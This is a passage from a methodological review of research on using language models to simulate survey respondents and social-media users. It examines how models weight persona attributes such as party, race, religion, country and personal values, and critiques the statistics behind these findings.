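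A researcher who wants to know what Black Republicans think about a question Pew has already asked could add up three published distributions and get a much closer estimate than any of these models gives. That isn't possible for a new question, where the model's errors on single attributes matter far more than its failure to combine them. If someone fixed those errors, collapse onto one attribute would become a serious problem.

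### Rare combinations

Models might also do worst on unusual people, such as Republican atheists, because they appear less often in training text and contradict a stereotype. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) reports a similar pattern in open-ended writing. Models were 9.7% less steerable toward personas with an unlikely combination of traits, such as a liberal who wants more military spending, and sometimes expressed the stereotypical view instead.

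Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured how unusual a combination is by dividing its real frequency by the frequency expected if the attributes were unrelated. The ratio was as low as 0.14 for the rarest profiles. At first, the rarest combinations did have the largest errors. But rare groups have few real respondents, so the survey's own figures for them are unreliable, and even a perfect simulation would appear to miss. For a group of $n$ people, the expected distance is approximately

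$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\;\sum_k \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

With four equally popular options, sampling noise alone would produce an apparent error of about 15 points for a sample of 20 people and 7 points for 100. Republican atheists had an apparent error of 27.7 points. Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute 9.9 of those points to sampling noise, leaving 17.8. After this correction, the error was no higher for rare combinations than for common ones, and if anything slightly lower.

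Simple subtraction removes too much, though, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge. When the model's error is large and the noise is small, the noise sometimes increases the apparent error and sometimes reduces it, so its average effect is smaller than 9.9 points. If the squares of the error and the noise add, as they often do when errors are independent, the model's real error for Republican atheists would be about 25.9 points, slightly above GPT-4o-mini's average of 23.8 for two attributes. Subtraction could therefore hide a modestly larger error for rare groups.

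Their other check avoids the problem by using only groups with at least 100 respondents and applying no correction. Among these groups, the correlation between how common a combination is and how badly the model simulates it was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that moderately unusual combinations are no harder to simulate than ordinary ones. The check leaves out the smallest groups, including the thirty or so Black Republicans in a typical wave, and the survey can't show whether those groups are harder to simulate.

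Sampling noise is a less convincing explanation for what Liu and colleagues found. Their personas state the opinion the model is supposed to express, so the model's answers aren't compared with those of a small survey group. A model could easily have trouble arguing for higher military spending as a liberal and still be no worse at estimating how Black Republicans answer a multiple-choice question.

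## Which identity the model keeps, compared with what predicts real opinion

Dropping an attribute that hardly affects real people's opinions does little harm. If models always kept the more important of two attributes, a simulated Black Republican would answer like other Republicans on party-political questions and like other Black Americans where race matters more. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether models do this by comparing the attributes that models keep with those that most divide real Americans.

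### Rankings for one attribute at a time

The seven attributes were ranked by how far real respondents who share a value, such as Catholic, differ in their answers from the whole population. The measure is total variation distance, averaged over the questions in a survey wave and over the attribute's values. Religion ranked first on most of the 15 waves. Race led on crime and the economy, and party led only on the political waves.

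The order is different in GPT-4o-mini's answers, where party comes first on 12 of the 15 topics. The table shows the average distance from the population, in percentage points, for four of the attributes.

| Attribute | Real respondents | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Race | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Party | 7.1 | 13.0 |
| Gender | 3.9 | 7.4 |

The model nearly doubles the effects of party and gender and leaves those of race and religion at about their real size. Rennard and Xypolopoulos say the model makes every attribute about equally distinctive, but that doesn't fit these four very well, since the gap between the highest and lowest is 5.6 points in the model and 4.9 among real people.

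They also calculated the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It averages 0.36 across topics for GPT-4o-mini and between 0.46 and 0.55 for the other models. The models must also have other attributes in the wrong order on many topics, because a model that only moved party from third place to first, and kept the other six attributes in the correct order, would still have a correlation of 0.89.

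### Which of two attributes the model keeps

When a case with two attributes counted as collapse, Rennard and Xypolopoulos treated the attribute whose error better matched the pair's error as the one the model had kept. The attribute that matters more among real people is the one whose group differs more from the population on the question. For Black Republicans, for example, this is race if Black respondents are further from the population than Republicans are.

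Across the eight models, the kept attribute was the one that matters more in 53.3% to 57.9% of cases. A model that chose without regard to real opinion would not score exactly 50%, because some attributes win more often than others on both sides. Suppose that, in contests between race and gender, race matters more to real people 65% of the time and a model keeps race 45% of the time. If the two are unrelated, they will agree in

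$$0.65 \times 0.45 + 0.35 \times 0.55 = 0.485$$

or 48.5% of cases. To find the chance level for the real data, Rennard and Xypolopoulos used a permutation test:

1. Group the contests by survey wave and by pair of attributes, so that all the race-and-gender contests from one wave are together.
2. Within each group, shuffle the labels that record which attribute matters more among real people. Each attribute keeps its overall rate, but the labels no longer belong to the right questions.
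3. Count how often the model's choices agree with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat this 500 times.

The chance level was between 50.4% and 52.2%, depending on the model. Every model did better than all 500 of its shuffles, so the agreement is not a coincidence, but it is only 3 to 7 points above chance.

Nearly all of that advantage comes from party. Models kept party in 54–62% of the contests where it matters more among real people and in 42–47% of the others. No other attribute's chance of being kept depended on its importance among real people.

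The permutation test gives the agreement expected by chance, but not the highest agreement a model could reach. When two groups are about equally far from the population, sampling noise can decide which one counts as more important, so even a perfect model would often disagree with the label. The 53–58% agreement therefore probably understates how well the models choose. But noise should largely average out over thousands of contests, and the models look no better on average. For each pair of attributes, Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared how often an attribute matters more among real people with how often models keep it. The figure for real people ranges from 22% to 78% across pairs, while the figure for models stays roughly between 43% and 53%.

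### Attributes kept too often and too seldom

Subtracting the first figure from the second shows whether models keep an attribute too often. The five models with full coverage kept gender 12.5 points too often and income 3.0 points too often, but religion 5.0 points too rarely and race 9.5 points too rarely. The shortfall for race appeared in all six older models that Rennard and Xypolopoulos could test for it, and on all 15 topics. On the wave about racial issues, the shortfall was 11.4 points.

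They also calculated the difference for individual values in GPT-4o-mini's results.

| Value | Kept too often (+) or too seldom (−), in points |
|---|---|
| White | +16.3 |
| Protestant | +6.4 |
| Catholic | +3.9 |
| Black | −19.0 |
| Asian | −19.0 |
| Mixed race | −19.3 |
| Atheist | −20.7 |
| Hispanic | −22.3 |
| Jewish | −23.0 |

Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that the model discards minority identities and keeps majority ones. The figures don't establish this, because a model that treated minority and majority identities alike could produce the same pattern. White respondents are a large part of the population, so their answers can't be very far from the population's, and race will rarely be the more important attribute for them. Suppose race is the more important attribute in 30% of contests for White personas and 65% for Black personas. A model that kept race 46% of the time for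 both groups would keep it 16 points too often for White personas and 19 points too rarely for Black personas.

Even if the model dropped "White", "Black" and "Jewish" equally often, the effects would be unequal. Dropping "White" from a persona loses little information about real opinions, while dropping "Black" or "Jewish" loses much more. Showing that the model is more likely to drop "Black" than "White" would require comparing the raw rates at which it keeps each value.

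The error-matching method can also count an attribute as kept when the model ignored it. For example, GPT-4o-mini ignored "Hispanic" on the question about job worries, so its error for Hispanic respondents includes their entire real difference from the population. If the model also ignores "Hispanic" when simulating Hispanic women, its error for the pair will include the same difference. The two errors will then be similar, and the method may count "Hispanic" as kept. This effect is probably small, because real group differences are much smaller than the models' errors. It also favors attributes with large real differences, so it can't explain why models seem to keep race and religion too rarely.

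### Why party can lead alone and lose in a pair

Rennard and Xypolopoulos's other comparison, between the model's own steering vectors, avoids these problems because it uses no survey data. The dominant attribute is the one whose shift is closer in direction to the shift for the pair.

Race won 39% of these contests and religion won 35%, and both lost to every other kind of attribute. These win rates are much better evidence than the retention figures that models suppress race and religion, because both are well below 50% without any adjustment for real opinion.

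Party beat race in 73% of contests and religion in 72%, but it lost to age, education and income. Age had the highest overall win rate, at 63%. This seems to contradict the ranking for single attributes, where party has the largest effect. If a model added the shifts from each attribute, the attribute with the larger shift should win, because it would pull the combined answer in its direction.

Some of the contradiction may come from comparing an average with a count. In an invented example, party shifts a model's answers by 40 points on two questions out of ten and by 5 points on the other eight, while age shifts them by 8 points on all ten. Party ranks first on average, with a shift of 12 points against 8 for age. But age has the larger shift on eight questions, and would probably dominate on most of those even if the model combined the two attributes perfectly. Party personas also include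 people who are neither Republicans nor Democrats, and a model may shift its answers very little for them.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos instead see a general tendency to suppress sensitive attributes, and regard party's dominance over race and religion as a special case. The results for race and religion fit that view, because GPT-4o-mini's average shift for each is larger than its shift for gender, yet gender dominates when paired with either. To distinguish suppression from an effect of averaging, one could check, for each question, whether the attribute with the larger shift on its own also dominates the pair.

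In either case, an attribute's effect in a one-attribute persona poorly predicts its effect in a longer one. For example, even if party alone changes a model's answers more than age alone does, party could easily fail to dominate a persona that states both.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) provides related evidence from inside one of the models, Mistral-7B. It compares how much 169 two-attribute groups differ in Pew's surveys with how far apart the model's internal representations of them are. After correction for searching the network for the location with the best match, the correlation there was about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party. For groups defined by race and religion, it was between 0.21 and 0.32, the lowest of the six attribute pairs. This suggests that the model represents differences between racial and religious groups poorly, even without a competing party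 label, but it doesn't show which attribute the model would keep in its answers.

### Newer models

Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on only two waves, one about crime and personal worries and one about science. The table compares them with the older models on the same cases, again showing how many percentage points too often or too seldom each model keeps an identity.

| | Race | Religion |
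|---|---|---|
| Older models | −7.3 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | −6.2 | −1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.0 | −3.1 |

Newer models show little sign of matching the real pattern better. GPT-5.5 comes about a point closer, and Claude Sonnet 5 does not improve. GPT-5.5 kept the more important attribute in 56.2% of cases, which is within the range of the older models.

The choice of waves seems to matter more than the model generation. Across all 15 waves, the older models kept gender 12.5 points too often. On these two waves, they kept it only 2.3 points too often, and GPT-5.5 kept it 1.0 point too rarely. Neither wave is explicitly political, so the comparison can't show whether newer models give party the right weight on political questions.

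### How secure the human ranking is

The claim that models drop the strongest influences on real opinion depends on religion and race being the strongest. Religion leads party by only 1.7 points and race leads it by 0.9, so fairly small changes in method could reverse the order.

One such choice is to count every value of an attribute equally, whatever its size. Rennard and Xypolopoulos use six values for race and three for party. The party values are presumably Republican, Democrat and Independent, which are the main options listed in the appendix to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. Suppose that 30% of Republicans, 50% of Independents and 70% of Democrats agree with a statement, and so do 44% of White people and 61% of every other racial group. If White people are 65% of the population, overall agreement is 50%. The gap between the parties is 40 points and the gap between White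 people and everyone else is 17. The averages are much closer:

$$\text{party: } \frac{20 + 0 + 20}{3} = 13.3 \qquad \text{race: } \frac{6 + 5 \times 11}{6} = 10.2$$

Independents pull the average for party down because they are in the middle, and the five smaller racial groups pull the average for race up. If racial groups were weighted by size, the average for race would be 7.8. The "Independent" category is also large. According to Pew Research Center, 37% of adults identified as neither Republican nor Democrat in 2020, and 44% did by 2026. Most of them lean toward one party or the other, so the category mixes people with quite different politics.

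Sampling noise makes small groups appear more distinctive than they are. This inflates the averages for race and religion more than the average for party, which has no groups that small. It can also make small groups look more important in the pair contests, which would exaggerate how often models wrongly drop "Jewish" or "Asian".

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also left Pew's survey weights out of the single-attribute ranking, although they used them for the retention results. These weights correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented in the panel, and applying them changes a single group's answers by 4.0 points on average. Much of that change probably cancels out because the population's answers shift in the same way, but 4.0 points is large compared with the gaps in the ranking.

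Race ranks much lower on a measure that takes group size into account. In ProMarket, Klaus Desmet and Romain Wacziarg describe their analysis of the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2016. They calculated how much of the probability that two random people answer a question differently comes from differences between groups. In 2016, religion still came first at 2.7%, followed by party at 2.3%, education at 2.2%, race at 1.3% and gender at 0.5%.

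A measure of how far a group is from the average, regardless of its size, suits someone simulating Jewish or Black respondents in particular. A measure that reflects group size is more useful for simulating the whole public. Gender ranks last among these attributes on both measures, so the finding that models keep it too often is fairly safe.

The mix of questions matters at least as much. Only 77 of the roughly 1,500 questions in the 15 waves come from the wave on political views. Others ask whether people trust their partner with money or understand what companies do with their data, and party presumably has little to do with those answers. By contrast, the party gap was more than twice the racial gap on Pew Research Center's 30 political values. The models' tendency to give party the most weight is therefore about right for a political poll but wrong for most of the panel's other subjects.

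The data are also from 2017 to 2021, and the prompts did not ask the models to answer for those years. *The political realignment of America* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on Stephen Jessee's analysis of more than 250,000 respondents surveyed in presidential election years from 2008 to 2024. On policy questions, differences by education grew, and differences between racial groups shrank sharply, mainly because Black and Hispanic respondents became more conservative. In a current survey, race would probably rank lower as a predictor of opinion on such questions, and education higher. A model that gives race less weight than it had in the 2017–2021 data may therefore be partly right about current opinion.

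Race still matters, even among people who share a party. Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026) sorted respondents to a November 2025 survey into nine groups. Half of White Democrats belonged to one of the two most liberal groups, compared with 19% of Hispanic Democrats and 12% of Black Democrats. Democrats also differed by age, with 26% of those under 30 in the most progressive group, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over.

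## European personas with 31 attributes and no party label

When a persona states a party, simulated Americans follow that party more closely than real Americans do. Suchecki and Florès gave their European personas no party or ideology, so any dominant attribute would have to be a different one. Each of the 14,000 personas describes one real respondent to the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries, so every simulated answer can be compared with the same person's real answer.

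The persona begins with the person's country. Nine background attributes follow: age, gender, type of place, years of education, main activity, household size, whether children have ever lived in the household, how comfortable the household's income feels, and health. The last 21 attributes are personal values, such as "caring for nature and the environment", each with the rating the respondent gave in the survey, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all". The 15 questions cover trust in other people, politics, immigration, income differences, authority, climate change, religion and life satisfaction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question in a separate call, so no answer could influence another. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones.

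### How strongly the persona determines the answer

The main measure is absolute explained variance (AEV), which is R² multiplied by the ratio of simulated to human variance. A value of 0.5 means that the variance the 31 attributes explain in the simulated answers is half the total variance in real people's answers. To estimate R², Suchecki and Florès fitted a regression to four-fifths of the respondents and predicted the answers of the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until they had a prediction for everyone.

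| Average over 15 questions | Real respondents | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Variance of answers (human = 1) | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Absolute explained variance | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |

The persona creates 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in real people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini follows the persona more strictly than Gemini does, but its answers vary less overall.

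GPT-5-mini's AEV exceeds the human figure most on whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn (1.22 against 0.23). Gemini has the same AEV on that question, but it exceeds the human figure by slightly more on whether most people can be trusted (1.21 against 0.17). An AEV above 1 means that simulated answers vary more because of the persona alone than real answers vary for all reasons combined. Interest in politics is the only question on which both models fall below the human figure, because nearly all their personas are "quite interested".

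Random error in people's answers makes them look less predictable than they are. But error would have to account for more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to explain the whole gap in predictability between people and GPT-5-mini. Bang and colleagues' American respondents were far more consistent than that would allow when they answered a second time.

### Values in place of country

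The table shows how the explained variation is divided among the three parts of the persona. The percentages are Shapley shares, and the figures in brackets are the same contributions in units of human variance.

| | Real respondents | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 32.3% (0.060) | 13.8% (0.087) | 8.9% (0.037) |
| Nine background attributes | 30.6% (0.059) | 33.4% (0.221) | 21.2% (0.081) |
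| 21 personal values | 37.1% (0.072) | 52.9% (0.310) | 69.9% (0.351) |

Country has a small percentage share in both models, but only GPT-5-mini underuses it, with about 60% of the effect country has on real people's answers. In Gemini's answers, country produces more variation than it does in real people's (0.087 against 0.060), and its share is small only because Gemini exaggerates the effects of the values and the background attributes even more.

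The totals also don't show how much country matters by itself. Among real people, country explains nearly as much as all 21 values together, which average less than 2% each.

### The leading attribute on each question

The next table lists the attribute with the largest Shapley share on each question. "Income" means how comfortable the person feels on the household's income.

| Question | Real respondents | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
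|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about climate change | Caring for nature, 48% | Caring for nature, 48% | Caring for nature, 70% |
| Personal responsibility for climate | Country, 32% | Caring for nature, 54% | Caring for nature, 62% |
| Government should reduce income differences | Country, 36% | Equal treatment, 48% | Equal treatment, 67% |
| Children should learn obedience | Country, 28% | Following rules, 39% | Following rules, 67% |
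| Country needs loyalty to its leaders | Country, 23% | Following rules, 18% | Following rules, 29% |
| How religious | Tradition, 41% | Country, 28% | Tradition, 31% |
| Satisfaction with life | Income, 29% | Income, 56% | Income, 36% |
| Influence on politics | Country, 43% | Country, 55% | Country, 36% |
| Confidence in taking part in politics | Country, 30% | Education, 23% | Education, 24% |
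| Interest in politics | Country, 22% | Strong government, 20% | Equal treatment, 13% |
| Allow immigrants of another ethnic group | Country, 38% | Country, 16% | Equal treatment, 19% |
| Immigrants make the country better | Country, 37% | Income, 17% | Understanding others, 17% |
| Most people can be trusted | Country, 42% | Country, 28% | Country, 23% |
| Most people are fair | Country, 41% | Income, 35% | Equal treatment, 16% |
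| Most people are helpful | Country, 55% | Helping others, 20% | Helping others, 35% |

Country is the leading attribute on 12 of the 15 questions among real people, four for Gemini and two for GPT-5-mini. A personal value leads on two questions among real people, seven for Gemini and 11 for GPT-5-mini.

Caring for nature is the attribute that most influences both models' answers on worry about climate change, as it is for real people. Gemini gives it the right share of the persona's total influence, but the whole persona has too much influence on its answers (an AEV of 0.29, against 0.17 for real people), which makes this a nearly pure case of over-determination. GPT-5-mini's excess comes almost entirely from caring for nature, which contributes 0.253 to its answers and 0.079 to real people's. The other 30 attributes together contribute 0.109 and 0.088.

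Redistribution is a worse failure, because the leading attribute is a poor guide to what real people say. Many Europeans evidently care a great deal about equal treatment and equal opportunities without wanting the government to reduce differences in income. Equal treatment contributes 0.013 to the variation in real answers on this question, 0.175 to Gemini's and 0.230 to GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini's figure is about 18 times the human one, and since variance grows with the square of a gap, the model probably exaggerates the difference in answers between people who rate equal treatment high and low about fourfold. "Following rules" is even further off on the obedience question, at 0.818 for GPT-5-mini and 0.024 for real people.

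None of the 21 values concerns a person's influence on politics, and the models do much better on this topic. Country, income and education are, in that order, the three leading attributes for real people, Gemini and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's AEV is 0.192, slightly below the human 0.204. On confidence in taking part in politics, education comes first in both models and second, after country, among real people. The models still overestimate both influence and confidence on average, by about 0.4 to 0.6 of a human standard deviation, so their answers are inaccurate even though the leading attributes are roughly right.

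### Closeness of meaning

In the table, the attribute closest in meaning to the question tends to dominate, which Suchecki and Florès call semantic anchoring. The pattern extends beyond values, since income and health are the natural attributes to consult about life satisfaction and have the most influence on those questions. When no attribute closely matches the question, country and education keep more of their importance.

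Real people sometimes follow the same pattern. Caring for nature is the strongest predictor of their worry about climate change, and tradition is the strongest predictor of their answers on religion, with a larger share of the explained variation than in either model. But among real people, country often predicts answers it has no obvious connection with. For example, it accounts for more than half of the explained variation on whether strangers are helpful.

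The evidence for the pattern depends on interpretation, because Suchecki and Florès did not measure how similar each attribute is to each question. Readers who already know that "equal treatment" has the largest Shapley share on redistribution will easily see the two as similar. Beforehand, they might have judged "helping and caring for others" to be just as similar, but its share in GPT-5-mini is 6%. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Hwang and colleagues that used a numerical measure of similarity to choose which of a person's past opinions to include in a persona. A proper test could compute such a measure for all 465 pairs of attribute and question here and check whether it predicts the Shapley shares better in the models than in people.

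The leading attribute's average share of the explained variation is about the same for real people (36.2%) as for Gemini (33.6%) and GPT-5-mini (36.4%). Dominance in the strict sense, where one attribute accounts for more than half of the explained variation, is the exception in these long personas. It occurs on one question for real people (whether others are helpful), three for Gemini and four for GPT-5-mini. The models differ from real people mostly in which attribute leads and in how much variation the whole persona creates.

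### Whether values displace country

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used the same round of the survey and found that country was nearly the only attribute that mattered. The personas had up to 20 attributes, including left-right position and a generic mention of party, but no personal values. When they included only gender, age and birth year, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and adding more attributes did not consistently improve it.

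The two results conflict less than they seem to. Wang compared averages for whole countries, and attributes such as gender can hardly improve those because they vary mostly within countries. The models were also much smaller, with seven and eight billion parameters. Within countries, their answers were almost unrelated to those of the real respondents, with a typical correlation of at most 0.028 in any condition, so the other attributes helped little there either.

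Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* by varying the persona within one experiment. They simulated World Values Survey respondents from ten countries, using personas built from either demographic attributes or the person's stated values. Including nationality affected accuracy greatly with the demographic personas but only modestly with the value personas. The researchers suggest that the values already contain much of the information in the nationality label.

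That may be true of the models, but it doesn't describe the Europeans well. Among real people, country still accounts for a third of the explained variation when the regression includes 21 of their values. A model that substitutes stated values for country therefore loses information that the values don't contain.

### Withholding the leading attributes

To test how much GPT-5-mini depends on the top three attributes for each question, Suchecki and Florès withheld them, either by deleting their lines or by marking them "not recorded". For the question on climate worry, these were caring for nature, understanding different people and equal treatment. The model answered every question as each of a thousand personas, using both of these versions and the complete persona.

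Deleting the lines for three of the 31 attributes lowered the AEV from 0.427 to 0.230, and marking those attributes "not recorded" lowered it to 0.219, so the three accounted for about half of the persona's effect. About 53% of individual answers changed after deletion, compared with about 30% when GPT-5-mini answered the same prompt twice.

The loss of explained variation after deletion was very uneven. The questions on life satisfaction and loyalty to leaders kept only about a tenth of theirs, and most personas moved to the same answer. Explained variation rose by 26% and 15% on the two immigration questions, where openness to new things became the leading attribute, though it had not been in the top three on either question before.

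Suchecki and Florès also estimated how far the other 28 attributes make up for the missing ones:

$$\frac{0.230 - 0.184}{0.427 - 0.184} = \frac{0.046}{0.243} \approx 0.19$$

Those 28 attributes explain 0.184 when the model sees the complete persona. They recover 19% of the missing contribution after deletion, and 14% when "not recorded" is used instead.

Even this small recovery may not be real. A regression with roughly 150 columns, fitted to 800 people at a time, fits some chance patterns, which makes its predictions for the other 200 people worse. This error is largest when much of the variation is unexplained. With complete personas, the unexplained part of GPT-5-mini's answers was 0.147 in the sample of 14,000 and 0.186, or 27% more, in the sample of 1,000, which gives an idea of the error's size. The 28 attributes left 0.429 unexplained before the removal and 0.198 after it. If both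 figures are 27% too high, the attributes explained about 0.27 in each case, and the average recovery disappears. The published confidence interval for the increase, 0.030 to 0.062, doesn't account for this error, because it comes from resampling people without refitting the regressions.

This correction is rough, and the main result still holds after it, since the persona would lose about two-fifths of its effect. The correction also doesn't explain the result on the immigration questions, where the answers became more varied and another attribute does seem to have taken over.

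An earlier run removed one attribute at a time. With only the first-ranked attribute removed, the second-ranked one became the leading attribute on 13 of the 15 questions. Suchecki and Florès regard this as their most direct evidence that the model moves down an ordered list of attributes. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the second-ranked attribute would have moved into first place even if the model's use of the other 30 attributes had not changed. The two exceptions are arguably more informative. The third-ranked attribute took over on obedience, and country took over on whether people are helpful.

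### A judge who relies on cues

Suchecki and Florès interpret these results with the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which describes how a judge uses cues to infer something they can't observe directly. A shopper judging whether a banana is ripe can use its color, which is informative, or the presence of a sticker, which isn't. The lens model separates a cue's validity (how well it predicts the truth) from its utilization (how much weight the judge gives it). A poor judge may have good cues but weight them wrongly.

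In the European experiment, the persona's attributes are the cues. Real people's answers show how well each attribute predicts an answer, and the model's answers show how much it uses each one. Both models rely heavily on the equal treatment attribute when answering the redistribution question, though it is a weak cue there. Country is a strong cue for whether people are seen as helpful, but both models use it too little relative to the other attributes.

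The models predict individuals' answers less well than a regression fitted to real answers using the same 31 attributes. The regression's predictions correlate at 0.44 with what people said, compared with 0.28 for Gemini's answers and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini's. Exaggerating every difference by the same factor would not lower a correlation, so over-determination alone can't explain the gap. Run-to-run variation and coarse answer scales may explain some of it, but the models' wrong weighting of the attributes probably explains a large part.

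The comparison with a judge who uses only a few cues fits less well, because on a measure of how many attributes effectively contribute to an answer, the models score between seven and eight and real people about six. The stronger evidence of simplicity comes from comparing answers across questions. Simulated answers to the 15 questions vary along about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for real answers, so a persona's answer to one question better predicts its answers to the others. Using the same few values for many questions could produce this. Bang and colleagues found similarly excessive correlations in personas with a party label, but the personas here have no such label, so it can't be necessary for the correlations.

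A match between cues and answers describes behavior. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, points out that researchers can only infer a human judge's use of cues from the judgments, but can examine a language model's use of cues directly in its internal states. Suchecki and Florès had access only to the answers, and they state that they have not identified what the models compute.

After the removals, the most common option's share of answers rose from 45% to 55%, and they conclude that the model shows no doubt when information is missing. That conclusion goes too far, because the prompt told the model to return one of the listed options and nothing else, so it had no way to express doubt.

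### How the prompt may have favored values

Country always came first and the values always came last, directly before the question. Language models can be sensitive to order, so position may account for some of the values' large share. Position can't easily explain which value leads, though. Caring for nature is 19th in the list of 21, but equal treatment is third and following rules is seventh, and seeking fun, the value right before the question, never reaches the top three. Randomizing the order would show how much position matters. Kumagae and Kaneko did this by drawing a new order for each simulated respondent.

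Several other features of the prompt could also have mattered:

- Values make up 21 of the 31 attributes. This gives them more chances to match a question, and it would tend to raise their combined share even if the model treated every line alike. The same count applies to the real respondents' regression, though, where the values reach only 37%.
- The prompt told the model to role-play "a consumer", although most of the questions are social or political. Nobody tested whether "a person" or "a voter" would give different results.
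- All the prompts were in English, and questions that mention the respondent's country said "your country", where the survey's interviewers name it. Both choices may have made country less influential than it would be in a national questionnaire.

The lack of party and ideology in the personas is the biggest limit on comparing these results with the American surveys. Equal treatment may have the most influence on answers about redistribution only because no other attribute in the persona is closer to the question. Left-right position is an obvious attribute to test against it, and because the European Social Survey records it, the test could use the same 14,000 people.

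## Removing partisan statements from simulated social media users

In the experiments so far, each persona answered questions alone. On a simulated social network, personas also react to each other, so too much weight on party can affect who follows whom as well as their answers. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested this by removing political statements from the personas while leaving the network's rules unchanged.

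The platform comes from *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), in which simulated users rarely followed anyone from the other party. Larooij and Törnberg tried six changes to the platform, including hiding follower counts and showing posts chronologically, but even the most successful one left the network heavily divided. They suggested that the division may come from the basic design of social media, though it could also come from the personas.

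### Personas and platform

Each persona describes a randomly chosen respondent to the 2020 American National Election Studies. It lists demographics such as gender, race, religion and income, along with the person's ideology, interests and view of the country's most important problems. Michailidis and colleagues also turned the survey's 0-to-100 warmth ratings of parties, politicians and groups into statements, using "You love" for ratings of 90 or more and "You hate" for ratings of 10 or less.

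They then removed three kinds of statement, one after another:

1. Love and hate statements, such as "You love Joe Biden".
2. Party identification, such as "You are a strong Democrat".
3. Past vote, such as "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020".

The removals are cumulative, so the last version lacks all three. It still contains a lot of political information, for example that someone is slightly liberal and worries about health care.

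At each step of the simulation, a user reads ten posts, then reposts one, shares a news headline with a comment, or does nothing. After a repost, the model receives the public biography and follower count of the post's author and decides whether the user follows them. In the main results, half of the feed favors posts from the other party, so users have many chances to interact across party lines.

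Most runs simulate 500 users over 5,000 steps, with ten runs per setting. The main results come from GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini gave similar results, though cost limited the GPT-5.4-mini runs to 200 users and 2,000 steps.

### Answers before the simulation

Before the users interacted, each persona answered questions about the two parties. It rated each party from 0 to 100, judged whether their members are honest, generous, selfish and so on, and said whether it would follow them. The table combines these answers with the links that later formed on the platform.

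| Persona | Gap in warmth between own and other party | Judgments of character | Cross-party ties on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points above the real respondents' gap | Own party good, other party bad, almost without exception | Almost none |
| No love or hate statements | About the same as the real gap | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Also no party | Below the real gap | Less one-sided | Largest increase; Republicans come close to real Twitter users |
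| Also no past vote | Below the real gap | Less one-sided | Democrats come close too |

Excess partisanship in simulated survey answers is a familiar result, but the 15 points may have a simpler cause. The love and hate statements come from the same 0-to-100 ratings that the questionnaire asks for. A respondent who rated one party 90 and the other 10 has a gap of 80 points, and is described in the persona as loving the first party and hating the second. If the model then answers 100 and 0, the gap grows to 100. The cutoffs used to turn ratings into statements could therefore produce much of the excess on their own, and removing the statements also removes part of the answer from the persona.

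The character judgments don't have this problem. With the full persona, every simulated Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. Removing the love and hate statements made no difference, and the judgments softened only when the party label was removed. The survey has no comparable questions, so there is no human benchmark for these judgments. The pattern resembles that in the European personas, where the attribute closest in meaning to a question tended to have the most influence.

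With all three kinds of statement removed, 46.0% of simulated Democrats and 22.4% of simulated Republicans said they would follow someone from the other party. Michailidis and colleagues compare these figures with rates of 33% for liberals and 20% for conservatives on Twitter, which come from *Homophily, Group Size, and the Diffusion of Political Information in Social Networks*, Halberstam and Knight's study of 2.2 million politically engaged users during the 2012 elections. The Twitter rates measure actual following rather than willingness to follow. Many people would be willing to follow someone from the other party but never do, so the close match for Republicans is weak evidence that the personas are realistic.

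### Who follows whom

The E–I index measures how far a network divides along party lines. It compares the number of external links (between parties, $EL$) with the number of internal links (within a party, $IL$):

$$EI = \frac{EL - IL}{EL + IL}$$

An EI index of −1 means that nobody follows anyone from the other party, and 0 means that half of the links are cross-party. The share of cross-party links is $(1 + EI)/2$. The index was −0.84 on Larooij and Törnberg's basic platform, so 8% of links were cross-party. Their best intervention, promoting posts that show empathy and reasoning, raised the index to −0.74, or 13% of links.

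Removing a few sentences from the personas had a larger effect. Full personas formed almost no cross-party links. When Michailidis and colleagues removed the love and hate statements and the party label, cross-party links increased sharply. For Republicans, the share of cross-party links came close to the 21.5% found in a study of about 4,000 state legislators on Twitter. Democrats reached that level only after the researchers also removed the past vote.

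Michailidis and colleagues overstate this change when they describe it as a move toward almost full integration. A network with 21.5% cross-party links has an E–I index of −0.57 and is still strongly divided. They acknowledge that the benchmarks aren't ideal. Legislators and people who follow politicians are probably more partisan than the ordinary Americans the personas describe, so the correct rate of cross-party links for this simulation could well be higher.

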